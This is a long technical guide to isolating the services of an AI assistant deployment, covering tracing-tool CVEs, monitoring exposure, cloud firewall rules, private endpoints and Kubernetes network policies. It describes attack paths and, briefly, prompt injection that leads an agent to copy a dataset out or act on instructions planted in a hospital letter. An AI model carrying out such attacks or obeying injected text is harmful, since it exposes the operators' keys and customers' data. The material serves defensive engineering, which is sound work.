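Langfuse, the tracing tool that Swiss AI Hub uses, stores a model provider key so that it can call language models itself, for example to grade stored answers. *CVE-2026-41487*, an entry published by Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, describes how an ordinary project member could obtain that key. The member changed the provider's address to their own server and asked Langfuse to test the connection, and Langfuse sent the key there. Version 3.167.0 fixed this in 2026.

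The flaw's severity score is only 5.4, since the attacker must already belong to the project. But it undermines G's purpose of keeping provider keys in one place. An operator could instead give Langfuse a limited internal key and let it call models through G. This adds a connection from D to G, but a firewall can then block D's other outbound traffic. A stolen internal key is also useless to anyone who cannot connect to G.

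Langfuse has also had a webhook flaw similar to MLflow's. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-9799* rates it 5.0 and considers it difficult to exploit.

An attacker with no route to D can also go through the browser of a staff member who has one. Phoenix, Arize's tracing tool, put parts of web requests into its login and logout pages without removing any code they contained. Aikido's *arize-phoenix is vulnerable to Cross-site Scripting (XSS)* (2025) lists versions 10.0.0 to 12.2.0 as affected. An attacker could send a staff member a crafted link, and the page it opened would run the attacker's script in that person's browser.

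Stored traces could also carry such a script. Anyone who can send text to F can put text into S, because F's spans include it, and D later displays that text to staff. If D treated the text as part of the web page instead of as plain text, a customer's message could run code in an employee's browser. The Phoenix flaw was different, but an operator should test for this one too, because no firewall rule separates such a message from any other trace.

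### What monitoring tools let a visitor do

Prometheus is a widely used program for collecting measurements. Its *Security model* presumes that untrusted users can reach the web interface and read every measurement in the database. The project does not consider measurements secret, though it still advises against opening the interface to the internet. Treating measurements as non-secret is reasonable for token counts and waiting times, but it becomes a problem if a developer labels each measurement with a customer's name.

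Other programs from the Prometheus project give a visitor more power.

| Program | Its purpose | What anyone who can connect may do |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Collects and stores measurements | Read all of them |
| Pushgateway | Accepts measurements from short-lived programs | Create, change or delete the measurements it holds |
| Alertmanager | Sends alerts to staff | Create and resolve alerts, or silence them |
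| Blackbox exporter | Tests whether other services respond | Make it send requests to any address it can reach |

The table describes the programs without a login, though operators can add one. The Blackbox exporter needs particular care because it must have a route to every service it tests, and anyone who connects to it can choose the target in their request. If the operator lets it test all ten services and F can connect to it, an intruder on F can use it to send requests to services that F's own firewall rules block. Only Prometheus should be able to connect to the exporter.

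In Grafana, a popular dashboard program, permission to see a dashboard does not limit what a user can query in the database behind it. Suppose the company gives its support staff a dashboard with one chart, which shows errors per day from S. An older edition of Grafana's documentation warns that a user with the lowest role, Viewer, can send any query to any data source in the organisation, so support staff could read customers' prompts. The operator can prevent this by giving the chart its own account on S, with access only to the error counts.

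Grafana also fetches data on its users' behalf, so someone who can choose a data source's address may be able to make it contact other internal services. Grafana recommends a list of permitted addresses and a firewall that blocks the program from reaching sensitive services. The example already has such a firewall, since D can connect only to S.

The OpenTelemetry collector, the program that would do T's work, can require a token or password from each sender. OpenTelemetry's *Collector hosting best practices* recommends this, along with giving the collector no more permissions than it needs. Some optional collector components find new services automatically, which requires extra permissions on Kubernetes. An intruder on T would gain those permissions, so an operator with ten known services is better off listing them by hand.

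### Who opens the connection

In the example, F, O, G and I each push their records by opening a connection to T. T could instead pull the records by connecting to each service in turn. Both arrangements need four connections, but they expose different services.

| Arrangement | Services an intruder on F could reach, directly or in steps | Services an intruder on T could reach, directly or in steps |
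|---|---|---|
| Services push to T | O, T, G, I, the cache, the vector store, S | S |
| T pulls from the services | O, G, I, the cache, the vector store | F, O, G, I, the cache, the vector store, S |

Pulling keeps an intruder on F from connecting to T or S, but it makes T a much more valuable machine to take over. T still reads F's replies, so the intruder could attack T through a flaw in how it reads records. The intruder would have to wait for T to connect and could not try T's other ports.

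Most deployments have both arrangements, because Prometheus pulls measurements while programs usually push traces. If one collector does both jobs, F can connect to T, and T can connect to F, O, G and I. An intruder on F can then reach I in two steps, through T, instead of three, through O and G.

Using two collectors avoids this. T receives traces and can connect only to S, so an intruder on F can still attack T but can reach only S from there. A separate Prometheus server pulls measurements and accepts connections only from D. It remains a valuable target because it can connect to four services, but none of them can open a connection to it.

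When Prometheus pulls measurements from I, the reverse proxy in front of I should let it use only /metrics. vLLM serves that path on the same port as its other functions, so a firewall rule that lets Prometheus read the measurements also lets it send a request to /pause, which works without a key.

### Deleted and forged records

Intruders who can change records can mislead investigators by deleting the spans that show their commands, adding false ones to make another service look responsible, or silencing an alert before anyone sees it. At DeepSeek, anyone who found the database could have altered the logs as well as read them.

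Pushing has the advantage that an intruder who controls only F cannot reach records that F has already sent to T. If T collected log files from F every 30 seconds, the intruder would have up to 30 seconds to edit each entry before T collected it. With either arrangement, an intruder with full control of F can stop it from producing accurate records, so an alert should fire if records from F suddenly stop.

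To protect records already in S, the operator can allow T's account on S to add records but not read, change or delete them, and allow D's account only to read. Deletion then requires a separate administrative account whose password is not stored on any of the ten services. Some tracing tools treat a second record with the same identifier as an update to the first, so the operator should test whether T's account can overwrite old records this way.

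An intruder who gains administrator rights on S can bypass these restrictions, so important records also need a copy in storage where nobody can change or delete them until a set date. Many cloud storage services offer such a lock. On premises, a separate machine that accepts new records and has no remote deletion function gives similar protection, though someone with physical access could still destroy it.

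Forgery is harder to prevent than deletion. A span names the service that produced it, and an intruder on F can write "orchestrator" in that field. If each service has its own credential for T, T can add the sender's identity itself and reject spans that name a different sender. Similarly, a service from which Prometheus pulls measurements cannot, by default, label them as another service's. The Pushgateway usually bypasses this protection, and anyone with access to it can then create any measurement in the database, according to the Prometheus documentation.

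F can still send false records of its own actions. Firewall logs can help expose this because F does not produce them. If F's spans show ten requests to O in an hour but the firewall logged 400 connections, someone should investigate.

An intruder on T is in a stronger position, since all traces pass through it before they reach S. T may also keep waiting records on disk, and OpenTelemetry advises operators to restrict access to those directories to prevent tampering. If operators send security records, such as logins and firewall logs, to the locked storage by a route that avoids T, an intruder on T cannot alter every record of what happened.

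### Removing secrets and limiting retention

The OpenTelemetry collector can remove sensitive data before it passes records on. The operator lists the fields to keep, and the collector deletes all others. It then searches the remaining fields for patterns, such as the Visa and MasterCard numbers in OpenTelemetry's example, and masks any matches.

Redaction patterns work well for data with a fixed form, including many API keys, but do poorly on a customer's description of an illness or a password that looks like an ordinary word. If the operator keeps the chat history field, much of the private information in it will pass through unredacted.

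Removing secrets at T also comes too late to protect them from an intruder there. F, O and G can remove secrets before sending anything, using a function that OpenTelemetry proposes. The function would change or divert a span's contents inside the program that creates the span.

For production systems that need the conversation text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Staff can then use the traces to investigate slow requests without being able to read conversations. The function that stores the text separately should run for every request, even those whose traces the operator discards to save space. An operator who keeps one trace in a hundred could therefore store the text of all hundred requests, unless the function also selects which text to keep.

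Keeping text separately also makes it easier to protect some records while deleting others. Locked storage prevents the deletion of evidence, but also of a password logged by accident or a customer's address. The operator can lock only a short record of each request, with the time, the services involved and the tools called, and keep the text in ordinary storage that deletes it automatically. A company might keep the text for 14 days and the short records for a year. If traffic is steady, an intruder could then read about 84% less text at any one time than if the company kept it for 90 days.

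The drawback is that investigators who discover a break-in after a month can see which tools an agent called but not the text that led it to call them. Companies that usually discover problems late may need to keep the text longer. Even a short retention period doesn't make a recorded key safe, because an intruder may have copied it on the first day. Staff who find a working key in a trace should revoke it as well as delete it.

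## How are these services kept internal-only in a public cloud?

A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network that a customer sets up inside a cloud provider's data centres. The customer chooses the addresses, divides them into subnets and writes the firewall rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud use the name VPC, while Microsoft's Azure calls its similar service a "virtual network". An operator can limit traffic to the example's twelve connections on any of the three, but the default settings often allow many more.

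### An address plan

Suppose the company rebuilds its deployment in one VPC with the range 10.20.0.0/16, which contains 65,536 addresses. Each subnet gets a block of 256.

| Subnet | Block | What it holds | Route to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10.20.0.0/24 | P | Yes |
| Front | 10.20.1.0/24 | F | No |
| Control | 10.20.2.0/24 | O, G | No |
| Inference | 10.20.3.0/24 | I | No |
| Data | 10.20.4.0/24 | C, V | No |
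| Monitoring | 10.20.5.0/24 | T, S, D | No |
| Endpoints | 10.20.6.0/24 | Private addresses for services that the cloud provider runs | No |

The company should first check that its offices don't already use 10.20.0.0/16, because joining two networks with overlapping addresses is difficult. Microsoft also warns against using 172.17.0.0/16, Docker's default range, for private connections to its AI platform, Foundry.

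On AWS, a subnet's route table determines whether it is public or private. According to AWS's *Subnet route tables*, a public subnet has a route that sends traffic for outside addresses to an internet gateway. The private subnets in this plan have no such route. Besides a route to the gateway, P needs its own public address. On Azure and Google Cloud, exposure depends mainly on whether a machine has a public address, so the company gives one only to P.

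A subnet with no route table of its own uses the VPC's main one. If someone adds a route to the internet to the main table, every such subnet gets it, including any created later. AWS suggests leaving the main table in its original state and explicitly assigning a table to each new subnet.

### What a private subnet leaves open

Every route table in an AWS VPC contains a local route that covers the VPC's whole range. An intruder on the machine at 10.20.1.10 can therefore still send packets to the cache at 10.20.4.10. Beginners often miss this because a connection test from home fails whether or not the cache is isolated from other machines in the VPC.

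An operator can add a more specific route that sends all of a subnet's traffic through a firewall machine. This is useful for inspecting the contents of connections, but it adds a machine to maintain, and the firewall rules attached to each service can already block F from C.

Whether they do so by default depends on the provider:

- On AWS, a new set of rules accepts no incoming connections. But a machine that someone launches without choosing a set joins the VPC's default one, whose members may all connect to one another. If all ten services started that way, all 90 connections would be open.
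- On Azure, every set of rules begins with one that allows all traffic within the virtual network. Microsoft doesn't let operators delete it, but a rule with a lower number overrides it. The default has number 65000, and operators can use 100 to 4096 for their own.
- On Google Cloud, the ready-made default network accepts connections between its machines on every TCP port. Google Cloud also lists default rules that accept remote logins over SSH and Microsoft's Remote Desktop from any address on the internet. The company should create its own network without these rules.

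### Twelve connections as firewall rules

In AWS, a security group is a set of rules that an operator attaches to machines. AWS enforces the rules outside the machine's operating system, so an intruder with administrator rights on F cannot switch them off from there. The rules also apply to traffic between machines in the same subnet. The company creates ten security groups, one for each service.

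| From group | To group | Port | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | F | 8000 | Customers' messages |
| F | O | 8080 | Tasks |
| O | G | 4000 | Model requests |
| G | I | 8443 | Model requests, to the proxy on I's side |
| O | C | 6379 | Sessions, job queue, recent results |
| O | V | 6333 | Document searches |
| F | T | 4317 | Traces |
| O | T | 4317 | Traces |
| G | T | 4317 | Traces |
| I | T | 4317 | Timings and token counts |
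| T | S | 8123 | Records to store |
| D | S | 8123 | Searches by staff |

The port numbers are examples, and the operator should use the ports the installed software listens on. Each row becomes two rules, an inbound rule on the destination's group and an outbound rule on the source's group. A new AWS group permits all outbound traffic, so the outbound rules have no effect until the operator deletes that permission.

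Traffic outside the twelve connections needs a few more rules. P accepts traffic on port 443 from the internet, I's machines accept traffic on any port from I's own group, and D accepts connections from staff. G needs either a private endpoint or address translation to reach outside model providers.

AWS's *Security group rules* explains that a group can contain only rules that allow traffic, and that a machine with several groups gets the combined permissions of all of them. Adding one broad group can therefore undo the restrictions set by the others. Suppose an administrator, to make a new backup tool work, creates a group called "internal" that accepts everything from 10.20.0.0/16 and attaches it to all ten services. F can now connect to everything, even though the table's rules are still in place.

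Writing the rules for subnets instead of groups would also allow too many connections. Without ports in the rules or filtering inside each subnet, the plan permits 31 of the 90 connections instead of 12. F could open connections to five services (O, G, T, S and D) instead of two. Adding ports to the rules helps only where services in the same subnet listen on different ones.

### Groups as sources, and replies

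Each rule names a group as its source, not an address. If the company adds twelve machines to I, it puts them in I's group and changes no rules. AWS counts a reference to a group as one rule toward its limits, however many machines the group contains. Azure has application security groups for the same purpose. Google Cloud recommends identifying machines by their service account, the identity that a machine's programs use to call cloud services.

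Group membership therefore works like a credential. Anyone with permission to put F in O's group can give F access to G, C and V without editing a firewall rule. AWS recommends letting only specific people and programs create or modify security groups.

Rules that identify a machine by its group stop working if the company routes traffic between the two subnets through a separate firewall machine, so the operator has to use addresses instead. Groups attach to network interfaces, so they usually cannot separate containers that share an interface, and those containers need rules inside the cluster.

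Security groups are stateful, which means the firewall tracks permitted connections. When F connects to O from a temporary port such as 50312, the firewall records both addresses, both ports and the protocol. O's reply matches that record in reverse, so the firewall lets it through, but O still can't open a new connection to F. AWS also offers network access control lists, which filter traffic at the edge of a subnet and keep no such record. The operator therefore has to permit replies to a wide range of temporary ports, so these lists work better as a coarse second layer than as the main defence.

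The firewall's connection tracking has two side effects. On Google Cloud, the record of a connection stays active only if at least one packet passes every ten minutes. An agent's task can easily go longer than that without sending a packet, so F and O should exchange small keep-alive messages. On Azure and Google Cloud, deleting a rule doesn't interrupt open connections. An administrator who discovers an intruder on F and blocks F's access to O may therefore leave the intruder's current connection working. Stopping the machine or detaching it from the network is safer.

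### When a separate account or network is worth its cost

The ten groups in one VPC are enough if the company only needs to control what can reach the services. A second network is most useful when the company is also worried about who can change the rules.

A cloud account is an administrative boundary. Someone who steals full administrator rights in one AWS account can rewrite every security group in it, but has no rights in another account unless the company has granted them. Keeping development and production in separate accounts makes sense because developers usually need broad rights. The locked copies of security records also belong in a separate account, and a tool that runs customers' code is a good candidate for one.

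Google Cloud lets projects share one network while different teams administer the network and the machines on it. Google Cloud's *About accessing the Vertex AI API* describes how network administrators control the subnets, routes and firewall rules in a central host project, while application teams create their machines in other projects attached to it. A developer who can rebuild F therefore cannot change what F may reach. Google Cloud's *Allow access to protected resources from private endpoint* describes a further separation, in which high-trust and low-trust projects that share a network belong to different perimeters, with separate rules for access to the AI service.

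The company has to maintain routes between separate networks, and it may pay for duplicate private endpoints and for traffic that crosses the boundary. Some security group references also stop working. AWS's *Update your security groups to reference peer security groups* notes that a rule can name a group in a directly connected VPC only if both VPCs are in the same region. Otherwise the rule has to list addresses, which someone has to keep up to date. A small company that splits its ten services over five accounts may well end up with broader rules than it would have written for a single account.

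### Private endpoints for managed services

Many companies rent some of the ten services from the cloud provider instead of running them. For example, the model might run on Amazon Bedrock and the documents might be kept in a storage service. Programs reach such services at public addresses by default, which would require an outbound route to the internet.

A private endpoint gives the managed service an address inside the company's own network. On AWS, the operator creates a network interface for Bedrock in the endpoints subnet, say at 10.20.6.10. Bedrock's usual hostname can then resolve to that address inside the VPC, so G's software needs no changes. G connects to 10.20.6.10 on port 443, and AWS carries the request to Bedrock. G's machine doesn't need a public address or an internet route. AWS (2026) extended this to the version of Bedrock that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

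The new address is inside the VPC, so F also has a local route to it. The operator should therefore give the endpoint a security group that accepts connections only from G.

The three providers handle each kind of service differently.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed models | Private endpoint for Bedrock | Private endpoint for Foundry | Private Service Connect endpoint for Google's services |
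| File storage | Private endpoint for S3 | A separate private endpoint for each type of storage | The same Private Service Connect endpoint |
| Managed Redis cache | Runs inside the customer's VPC | Private endpoint | Private connection only |
| How to close the public route | Policies that require requests to come through a given VPC or endpoint | Switch off public network access on each resource | A service perimeter |

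On Azure, two details can leave a service less isolated than the operator intended. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Private Link deployment* notes that firewall rules on a subnet don't apply to the private endpoints in it until someone enables this. Until then, an inbound rule meant to keep F away from the model's endpoint may do nothing, although an outbound rule on F would still work. Azure also requires a separate endpoint for each type of storage, so a company with an endpoint for ordinary files needs a second one if it starts using storage queues.

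Google's managed Redis cache, Memorystore, has no public address, but Google Cloud's *Security overview* still repeats the Redis developers' advice to keep untrusted clients away from it. The cache runs in a network that Google manages, and an operator's firewall rules apply only to machines in the operator's own network, so the operator needs an outbound rule on F to keep it from reaching the cache. Vector Search, a Google service that could serve as V, works through a Private Service Connect endpoint. Google Cloud's *About accessing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform services through Private Service Connect endpoints* specifies that connections go only from the customer to the service, so the service can't use the endpoint to open connections into the company's network.

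Some managed services can't sit behind such an endpoint. According to Microsoft's guide, full network isolation isn't available for Foundry's hosted agents or the new version of its agent service. Operators who need isolation should check that a product supports it before choosing one, because moving an agent later is much harder.

### What the endpoint's own policy adds

A security group controls which machines may connect to an endpoint. On AWS, the endpoint can also have a policy that limits which identities may use it, which actions they may take and which resources they may access. The default policy allows full access. AWS's guide to Bedrock gives a narrower example that only allows sending prompts to a model, with or without streaming the answer.

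AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies* explains that this policy doesn't replace the permissions attached to G's identity. Even if G's identity already allows only those two actions, an endpoint policy can add protection when an intruder on G brings credentials from elsewhere. For example, the intruder could use a key from their own AWS account to copy the company's documents to that account's storage through the company's storage endpoint. G's permissions don't block this, because the request doesn't use G's identity. A policy on the storage endpoint can refuse the request by accepting only the company's own identities and storage. A storage policy modeled on AWS's Bedrock example would not be enough, because that example restricts the actions but allows any identity and any resource.

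An Azure private endpoint connects to a single resource, such as one storage account, so an intruder can't use it to reach a storage account of their own.

Google Cloud's service perimeters, called VPC Service Controls, check whether a request's destination lies inside the company's perimeter. Bhangale (2026), in *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails*, gives the example of an agent that an attacker has persuaded to copy a dataset to an outside project. The firewall detects only an ordinary encrypted connection to Google's database service, and the agent has permission to read the data, but the perimeter blocks the copy. Google has also added rules for individual agents and tools, so an operator can let an agent read mail but not send it. Bhangale manages the product, and the post announces new features without giving test results.

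### Why the public address may stay open

Creating a private endpoint adds a private route to a service but usually doesn't remove the public one. Google Cloud says its private connections "don't eliminate public internet accessibility" for its AI platform. Anyone can still connect to the public address, but they need valid credentials to use the service.

Even if O reads documents from a storage service through a private endpoint, someone who steals O's credential can use it from anywhere at the service's public address, just as they could use a stolen provider key. The endpoint's policy doesn't apply to those requests.

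On Azure, administrators can close the public route to each resource by disabling public network access once the private endpoint works. Microsoft's *Implement private endpoints for storage accounts* states that this blocks public traffic even from addresses that the storage firewall would have allowed.

Switching off public access also exposes mistakes in name lookups. Azure uses the same name for the private and the public route. The name should resolve to the private address inside the network, which requires a private DNS zone linked to that network. Azure's web portal creates the zone automatically, but operators who use command-line tools or templates have to set it up themselves. If the zone is missing and public access is on, the name resolves to the public address, and connections may still work without anyone noticing that the private endpoint is unused. If public access is off,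 the connection fails, which alerts operators to the problem.

On AWS, the operator writes a policy that refuses requests from unexpected networks. AWS's *(Example) Restrict data access to your Amazon S3 data using VPC* shows such a policy for a single storage bucket. It denies reading, writing and listing unless the request comes from a named VPC. This would make O's stolen credential useless from the intruder's home, but the credential would still work from O and from any other machine in the VPC with access to the storage endpoint.

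A rule this strict can also block legitimate uses, because office staff and some AWS services acting for the company are outside the VPC. Companies are often surprised that a serverless function, which the provider runs on demand, runs in a network that AWS manages unless someone attaches it to the company's VPC. AWS points out that an unattached function can't use the company's storage endpoint, and that the endpoint's policy doesn't restrict what the function contacts.

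On Google Cloud, adding the AI platform to a service perimeter blocks all public access to it except from sources on an approved list. An agent deployed before its project is added to the perimeter is not protected by it and keeps its internet access, so the operator has to redeploy the agent. The perimeter also disables the platform's request and response logging, so a company that relies on those logs to investigate attacks has to record the same information elsewhere, for example at G.

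OpenAI offers a private connection from Azure to its own service. According to OpenAI, this changes only the network path, so requests still need an ordinary API key. A company that uses the private connection cannot also restrict access to a list of addresses or require certificates that identify the caller. The private connection keeps G's traffic off the public internet, but an address list would do more to stop someone who has stolen G's key from using it in another country. Stolen keys are probably the greater danger for most companies, since G's requests are encrypted on either route.

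### The metadata service

None of the rules in the table controls access to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where a program can get its machine's cloud credentials. AWS security groups don't filter this traffic, and Google Cloud always allows it. Azure also exempts it by default, but an operator can block it with a rule that names the AzurePlatformIMDS tag. On AWS, an operator can switch the service off for machines that don't need it.

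To get a session token on AWS, a program sends a PUT request, a type normally used for storing data, with a header that states how long the token should last. It then includes the token in a header with every read. A simple forged fetch fails because it can't make the PUT request needed to get a token. The operator has to make tokens compulsory, because otherwise the machine still answers requests without one. Azure and Google Cloud require a fixed header instead of a token. Neither method stops an attacker who can choose the request type and headers, as LiteLLM's forwarding routes allow.

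The hop limit restricts how far the reply containing the token can travel. Each router or similar device that forwards a packet counts as one hop. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches programs that run directly on the machine but expires before it reaches a container with its own network, which is one hop further away. A limit of 2 lets the reply reach the container. Some AWS machine images use 2 by default, so the operator should check the setting. A limit of 1 does not protect against a container that shares the machine's network, or against an intruder who has escaped from a container.

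An intruder who obtains credentials can do only what the machine's role permits. In the example, F, C and V need no cloud role. I needs to read the model's weights from one storage location, and G may need to read the provider keys from a secrets service. The worst role to leave on F would be one that can edit security groups, since an intruder could use it to open the other 78 connections. Google Cloud machines need particular attention because they can start with a default service account that, depending on the organisation's settings, may be able to edit most resources in the project.

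### How staff get in without public addresses

Administrators need to reach D, and occasionally the other services. The providers offer several ways to do this without giving each machine a public address and opening port 22 for SSH.

With a VPN, an employee's computer joins the private network over an encrypted connection. Azure Bastion lets the employee use a browser to log in to a machine inside the network, often called a jump box, and reach the internal services from there. With AWS's Session Manager, a small program on each machine opens an outbound connection to AWS and receives administrators' commands over it, so the machine accepts no incoming connections.

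Ray had no login of its own when *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine* (Bernsen and Thomas, 2024) was written. The paper recommended machines without public addresses, network rules in front of Ray's job service, and Google's Identity-Aware Proxy, which checks who a person is before passing on their connection.

Each method creates a path that an intruder might use. A jump box that can log in to all ten services is more valuable to an intruder than any one of them, so staff who only read charts should get access to D alone. No rule should let F connect to the jump box. Session Manager depends on cloud permissions instead of firewall rules, so an intruder who steals credentials with permission to start sessions could open a command line on I without using any of the twelve connections.

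### Services that become public by accident

A load balancer spreads incoming requests over several machines. AWS makes a new one internet-facing unless the operator chooses otherwise. On Google's and Azure's managed Kubernetes, an engineer who creates a service of the type "LoadBalancer" gets one with a public address unless an extra setting makes it internal. If an engineer uses that type without the setting to spread O's requests over three copies of G, the load balancer also passes requests from the internet to G's machines, even though those machines have only private addresses.

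Google's Kubernetes service creates firewall rules automatically when someone adds a service to the cluster, so the action that creates the load balancer can also let its traffic in, even if G has a strict rule. On ordinary machines, that rule would often block the traffic because it doesn't come from O's group. For some types of load balancer on Google Cloud, the operator's firewall rules control only how the load balancer reaches the machines behind it, not which ports the public address accepts.

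Managed clusters can also expose their control server to the internet. Amazon's managed Kubernetes gives this server a public address by default. The server requires a login, but someone with a stolen credential could use it from anywhere to start, change or delete any container in the cluster. The operator can limit access to the private network or to the company's own addresses.

Organisation-wide policies are a better defence than asking every engineer to remember these settings. They apply to many accounts or projects at once, and an administrator of a single account can't remove them.

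- On AWS, service control policies limit what the organisation's identities may do. The company can use them to forbid public addresses, internet-facing load balancers and machines with optional metadata tokens, with exceptions for the team that runs P. A separate feature, VPC Block Public Access, can block internet traffic for every subnet except those on a list, which here would contain only 10.20.0.0/24.
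- Azure Policy can refuse to create resources that have public network access, or change the setting automatically. It can also report existing ones.
- Google Cloud's organisation policies can restrict which machines may have public addresses and which types of load balancer a project may create. Operators can also write their own conditions for Kubernetes clusters.

The AWS block does not apply to subnets on its exception list, which includes P's subnet. An engineer could get around the block by putting a public load balancer for G in that subnet, so the ban on internet-facing load balancers has to cover this case.

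AWS can also apply the network restriction on credentials across a whole organisation. AWS (2025) introduced conditions that check whether a request came through an endpoint belonging to the organisation, so adding an endpoint doesn't require updating a list. An example on AWS's security blog uses one of these conditions to deny all access to storage except from the organisation's endpoints, the office's addresses and AWS's own services. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* warns that some services don't support the new conditions and that using the conditions with those services can have unintended results. For those services, it recommends the older conditions, which name each VPC or endpoint.

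A service control policy blocks future actions but doesn't change existing resources. If a company bans new public load balancers, existing ones stay public, so the company has to search for those too. Enforcing a strict policy all at once can also cut off undocumented traffic. Google Cloud's dry-run mode for perimeters and Azure's transition mode for a similar feature let the operator see which requests a policy would refuse before enforcing it.

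## How is the same separation built on premises and inside a container cluster?

AWS enforces its firewall rules outside the machines they protect, so an intruder with full control of the front-end model (F) cannot switch them off. A company with its own servers has to set up this enforcement itself, and can place the rules in a server's operating system, in the software that connects containers, in a proxy beside each service or in the network switches. The example still needs the same twelve connections, but where the rules run affects how an intruder could get around them.

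### A hospital's language model on one server

University Hospital Bonn lets staff use a language model with unanonymised patient records. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Radiologists tried it first, and it now serves more than 10,000 employees. It runs on one server in the hospital's data centre, with eight 80 GB NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

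Each program runs in a Docker container. Nginx is the proxy, Open WebUI is the chat front end, vLLM is the inference engine, and Prometheus and Grafana handle monitoring. These roughly correspond to the public proxy (P), F, the inference cluster (I) and the monitoring services in the example.

A container usually has its own network interfaces and routes, separate from the server's, and Docker connects containers through virtual networks. The hospital divides them into three zones:

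- The entry zone holds the proxy and accepts connections only from the hospital's intranet.
- The internal network holds the chat front end and the inference engine. It has no gateway, the device that would normally pass packets on to other networks.
- The exit zone is optional. It holds narrow outbound proxies for specific hospital systems, such as the directory server that checks staff logins.

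The server's own firewall also filters traffic between the containers and other networks, and it lets the exit zone contact only private addresses that the operator has listed. Because these rules run on the server itself (the host), someone who gains administrator rights inside one container can't change them without first breaking out of it. But all the containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an intruder who did break out could remove the rules and take over every service.

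A monitoring function checks whether a forbidden outbound connection has become possible and, if so, shuts containers down. This limits the harm from a faulty firewall update, but the function can only react once the route is open, so some data might leave first. A harmless configuration mistake could also take the assistant offline.

Nowak and colleagues list five threats and the main defences against each.

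| Threat | Main defences |
|---|---|
| Model weights, or the code that loads them, hide a program that tries to send data out | Internal network isolation, outbound filtering on the host |
| A software package or container image contains malware | Host firewall, isolation monitoring |
| An attacker tries to smuggle data out through the login exit | A separate proxy for logins, fixed destination addresses, a check of the login server's certificate |
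| An attacker runs commands in the chat front end, then tries to take over the host | Hardened proxy, reduced container privileges, outbound filtering on the host |
| An attacker finds keys or passwords in stored files | Secrets held in memory, read-only storage, few writable directories |

Most of these defences are meant to keep data from leaving. None of them stops an intruder on the chat front end from reaching the inference engine, because both are on the internal network. The intruder could probably try all of vLLM's ports, including any that need no key.

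An operator with a single Docker server can separate containers more finely by creating one network for each permitted connection. The example would need twelve networks with two members each. Either member could open a connection to the other, so the twelve networks would allow 24 of the 90 ordered pairs. F could reach P as well as the orchestrator (O) and the telemetry collector (T), and T could open connections to F, O, the gateway (G) and I. The operator would still need firewall rules to block connections in the reverse direction.

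### What the hospital's tests cover

The hospital published its deployment software with automated tests. The tests try to reach public addresses from inside the containers by ping and HTTPS. They also compare the firewall's rules and exceptions with the intended ones, and check which networks each container has joined, which ports the server exposes, and that the proxy rejects callers not on its list. Another test checks that containers shut down when a forbidden route opens. The system passed all the tests, and the hospital can rerun them after each update.

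In July 2025, 22 radiologists used the system for a week with ten prepared prompts. It ran a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Monitoring detected no external connections. The load was light, with 40 requests in the busiest hour and never more than two at once.

Nowak and colleagues report no attack on the system, so a week without detected connections is weak evidence of how it would withstand one. The users were hospital staff on the hospital's own network, and there may have been no attempts to connect out. The automated tests are better evidence because they attempt forbidden connections, but they mostly cover routes out of the server and do not test what a compromised front end could do to the inference engine.

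Running the model in-house still left some questions about patients' data. The data protection officer required the hospital to delete chats within 30 days, and the information security officer required a live audit.

Nowak and colleagues suggest that the same design could contain AI agents, and that agents using only internal clinical databases would face less prompt injection because the data is trusted. Containment is a reasonable expectation for data leaving the hospital. The claim about prompt injection is weaker, since hospital records can include letters and messages from outsiders. An agent that followed instructions in such a letter could change internal records, and rules on outbound traffic would not stop it.

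### Default deny in Kubernetes

A company with many servers will more often use Kubernetes, where all pods can reach one another by default. The operator restricts this traffic with network policies, after checking that the cluster can enforce them.

Kubernetes relies on a network plug-in, the software that connects the pods, to enforce network policies. It accepts a policy even if the plug-in cannot enforce it, and the policy then has no effect. Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* names Flannel as one plug-in that cannot enforce policies. Flannel was the default on Virtuozzo's platform for Kubernetes 1.29 and earlier. An operator could write a careful set of policies for a cluster that uses Flannel and still have all 90 connections open.

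Next, the operator puts the ten services in a namespace, a named division of the cluster, and gives each pod a label such as "app: cache". The following policy then closes the whole namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: assistant
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
```

The empty selector matches every pod in the namespace. The policy covers incoming and outgoing traffic but permits neither, so every new connection between the ten services fails. It also blocks DNS lookups, as the Kubernetes documentation warns, so services that find one another by name will stop working until another policy permits lookups.

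The operator then adds the permitted connections. This is the policy for the cache (C):

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: cache
  namespace: assistant
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: cache
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: orchestrator
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
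      port: 6379
```

This policy applies to pods labelled "app: cache" and allows them to accept connections only from pods labelled "app: orchestrator", on port 6379. It covers egress but lists no permitted destinations, so C cannot open connections. The default-deny policy already blocks outbound connections, but this one keeps them blocked for C if someone later deletes the default-deny policy.

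O also needs a policy that permits the same connection on its side. In total, the example needs ten policies for the services, one for default deny and one for DNS.

### Small mistakes that open a policy

Like AWS security groups, standard policies can only permit connections, and their permissions add up. One forgotten policy that allows all traffic therefore makes the stricter ones ineffective.

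Labels need the same protection as group membership in the cloud. Anyone with permission to create pods in the namespace can label one "app: orchestrator" and connect to C. F's pod should not have permission to create or relabel pods.

A single dash can also change who gets in. Suppose O and G are in a namespace called "control" and C is in another. The rule for C then has to name both the namespace and the pod:

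```yaml
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: control
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: orchestrator
```

A second dash, in front of "podSelector", would make the rule accept any pod in "control", plus any pod labelled as an orchestrator in C's own namespace. G could then reach the cache, and Kubernetes would report no error because both versions are valid.

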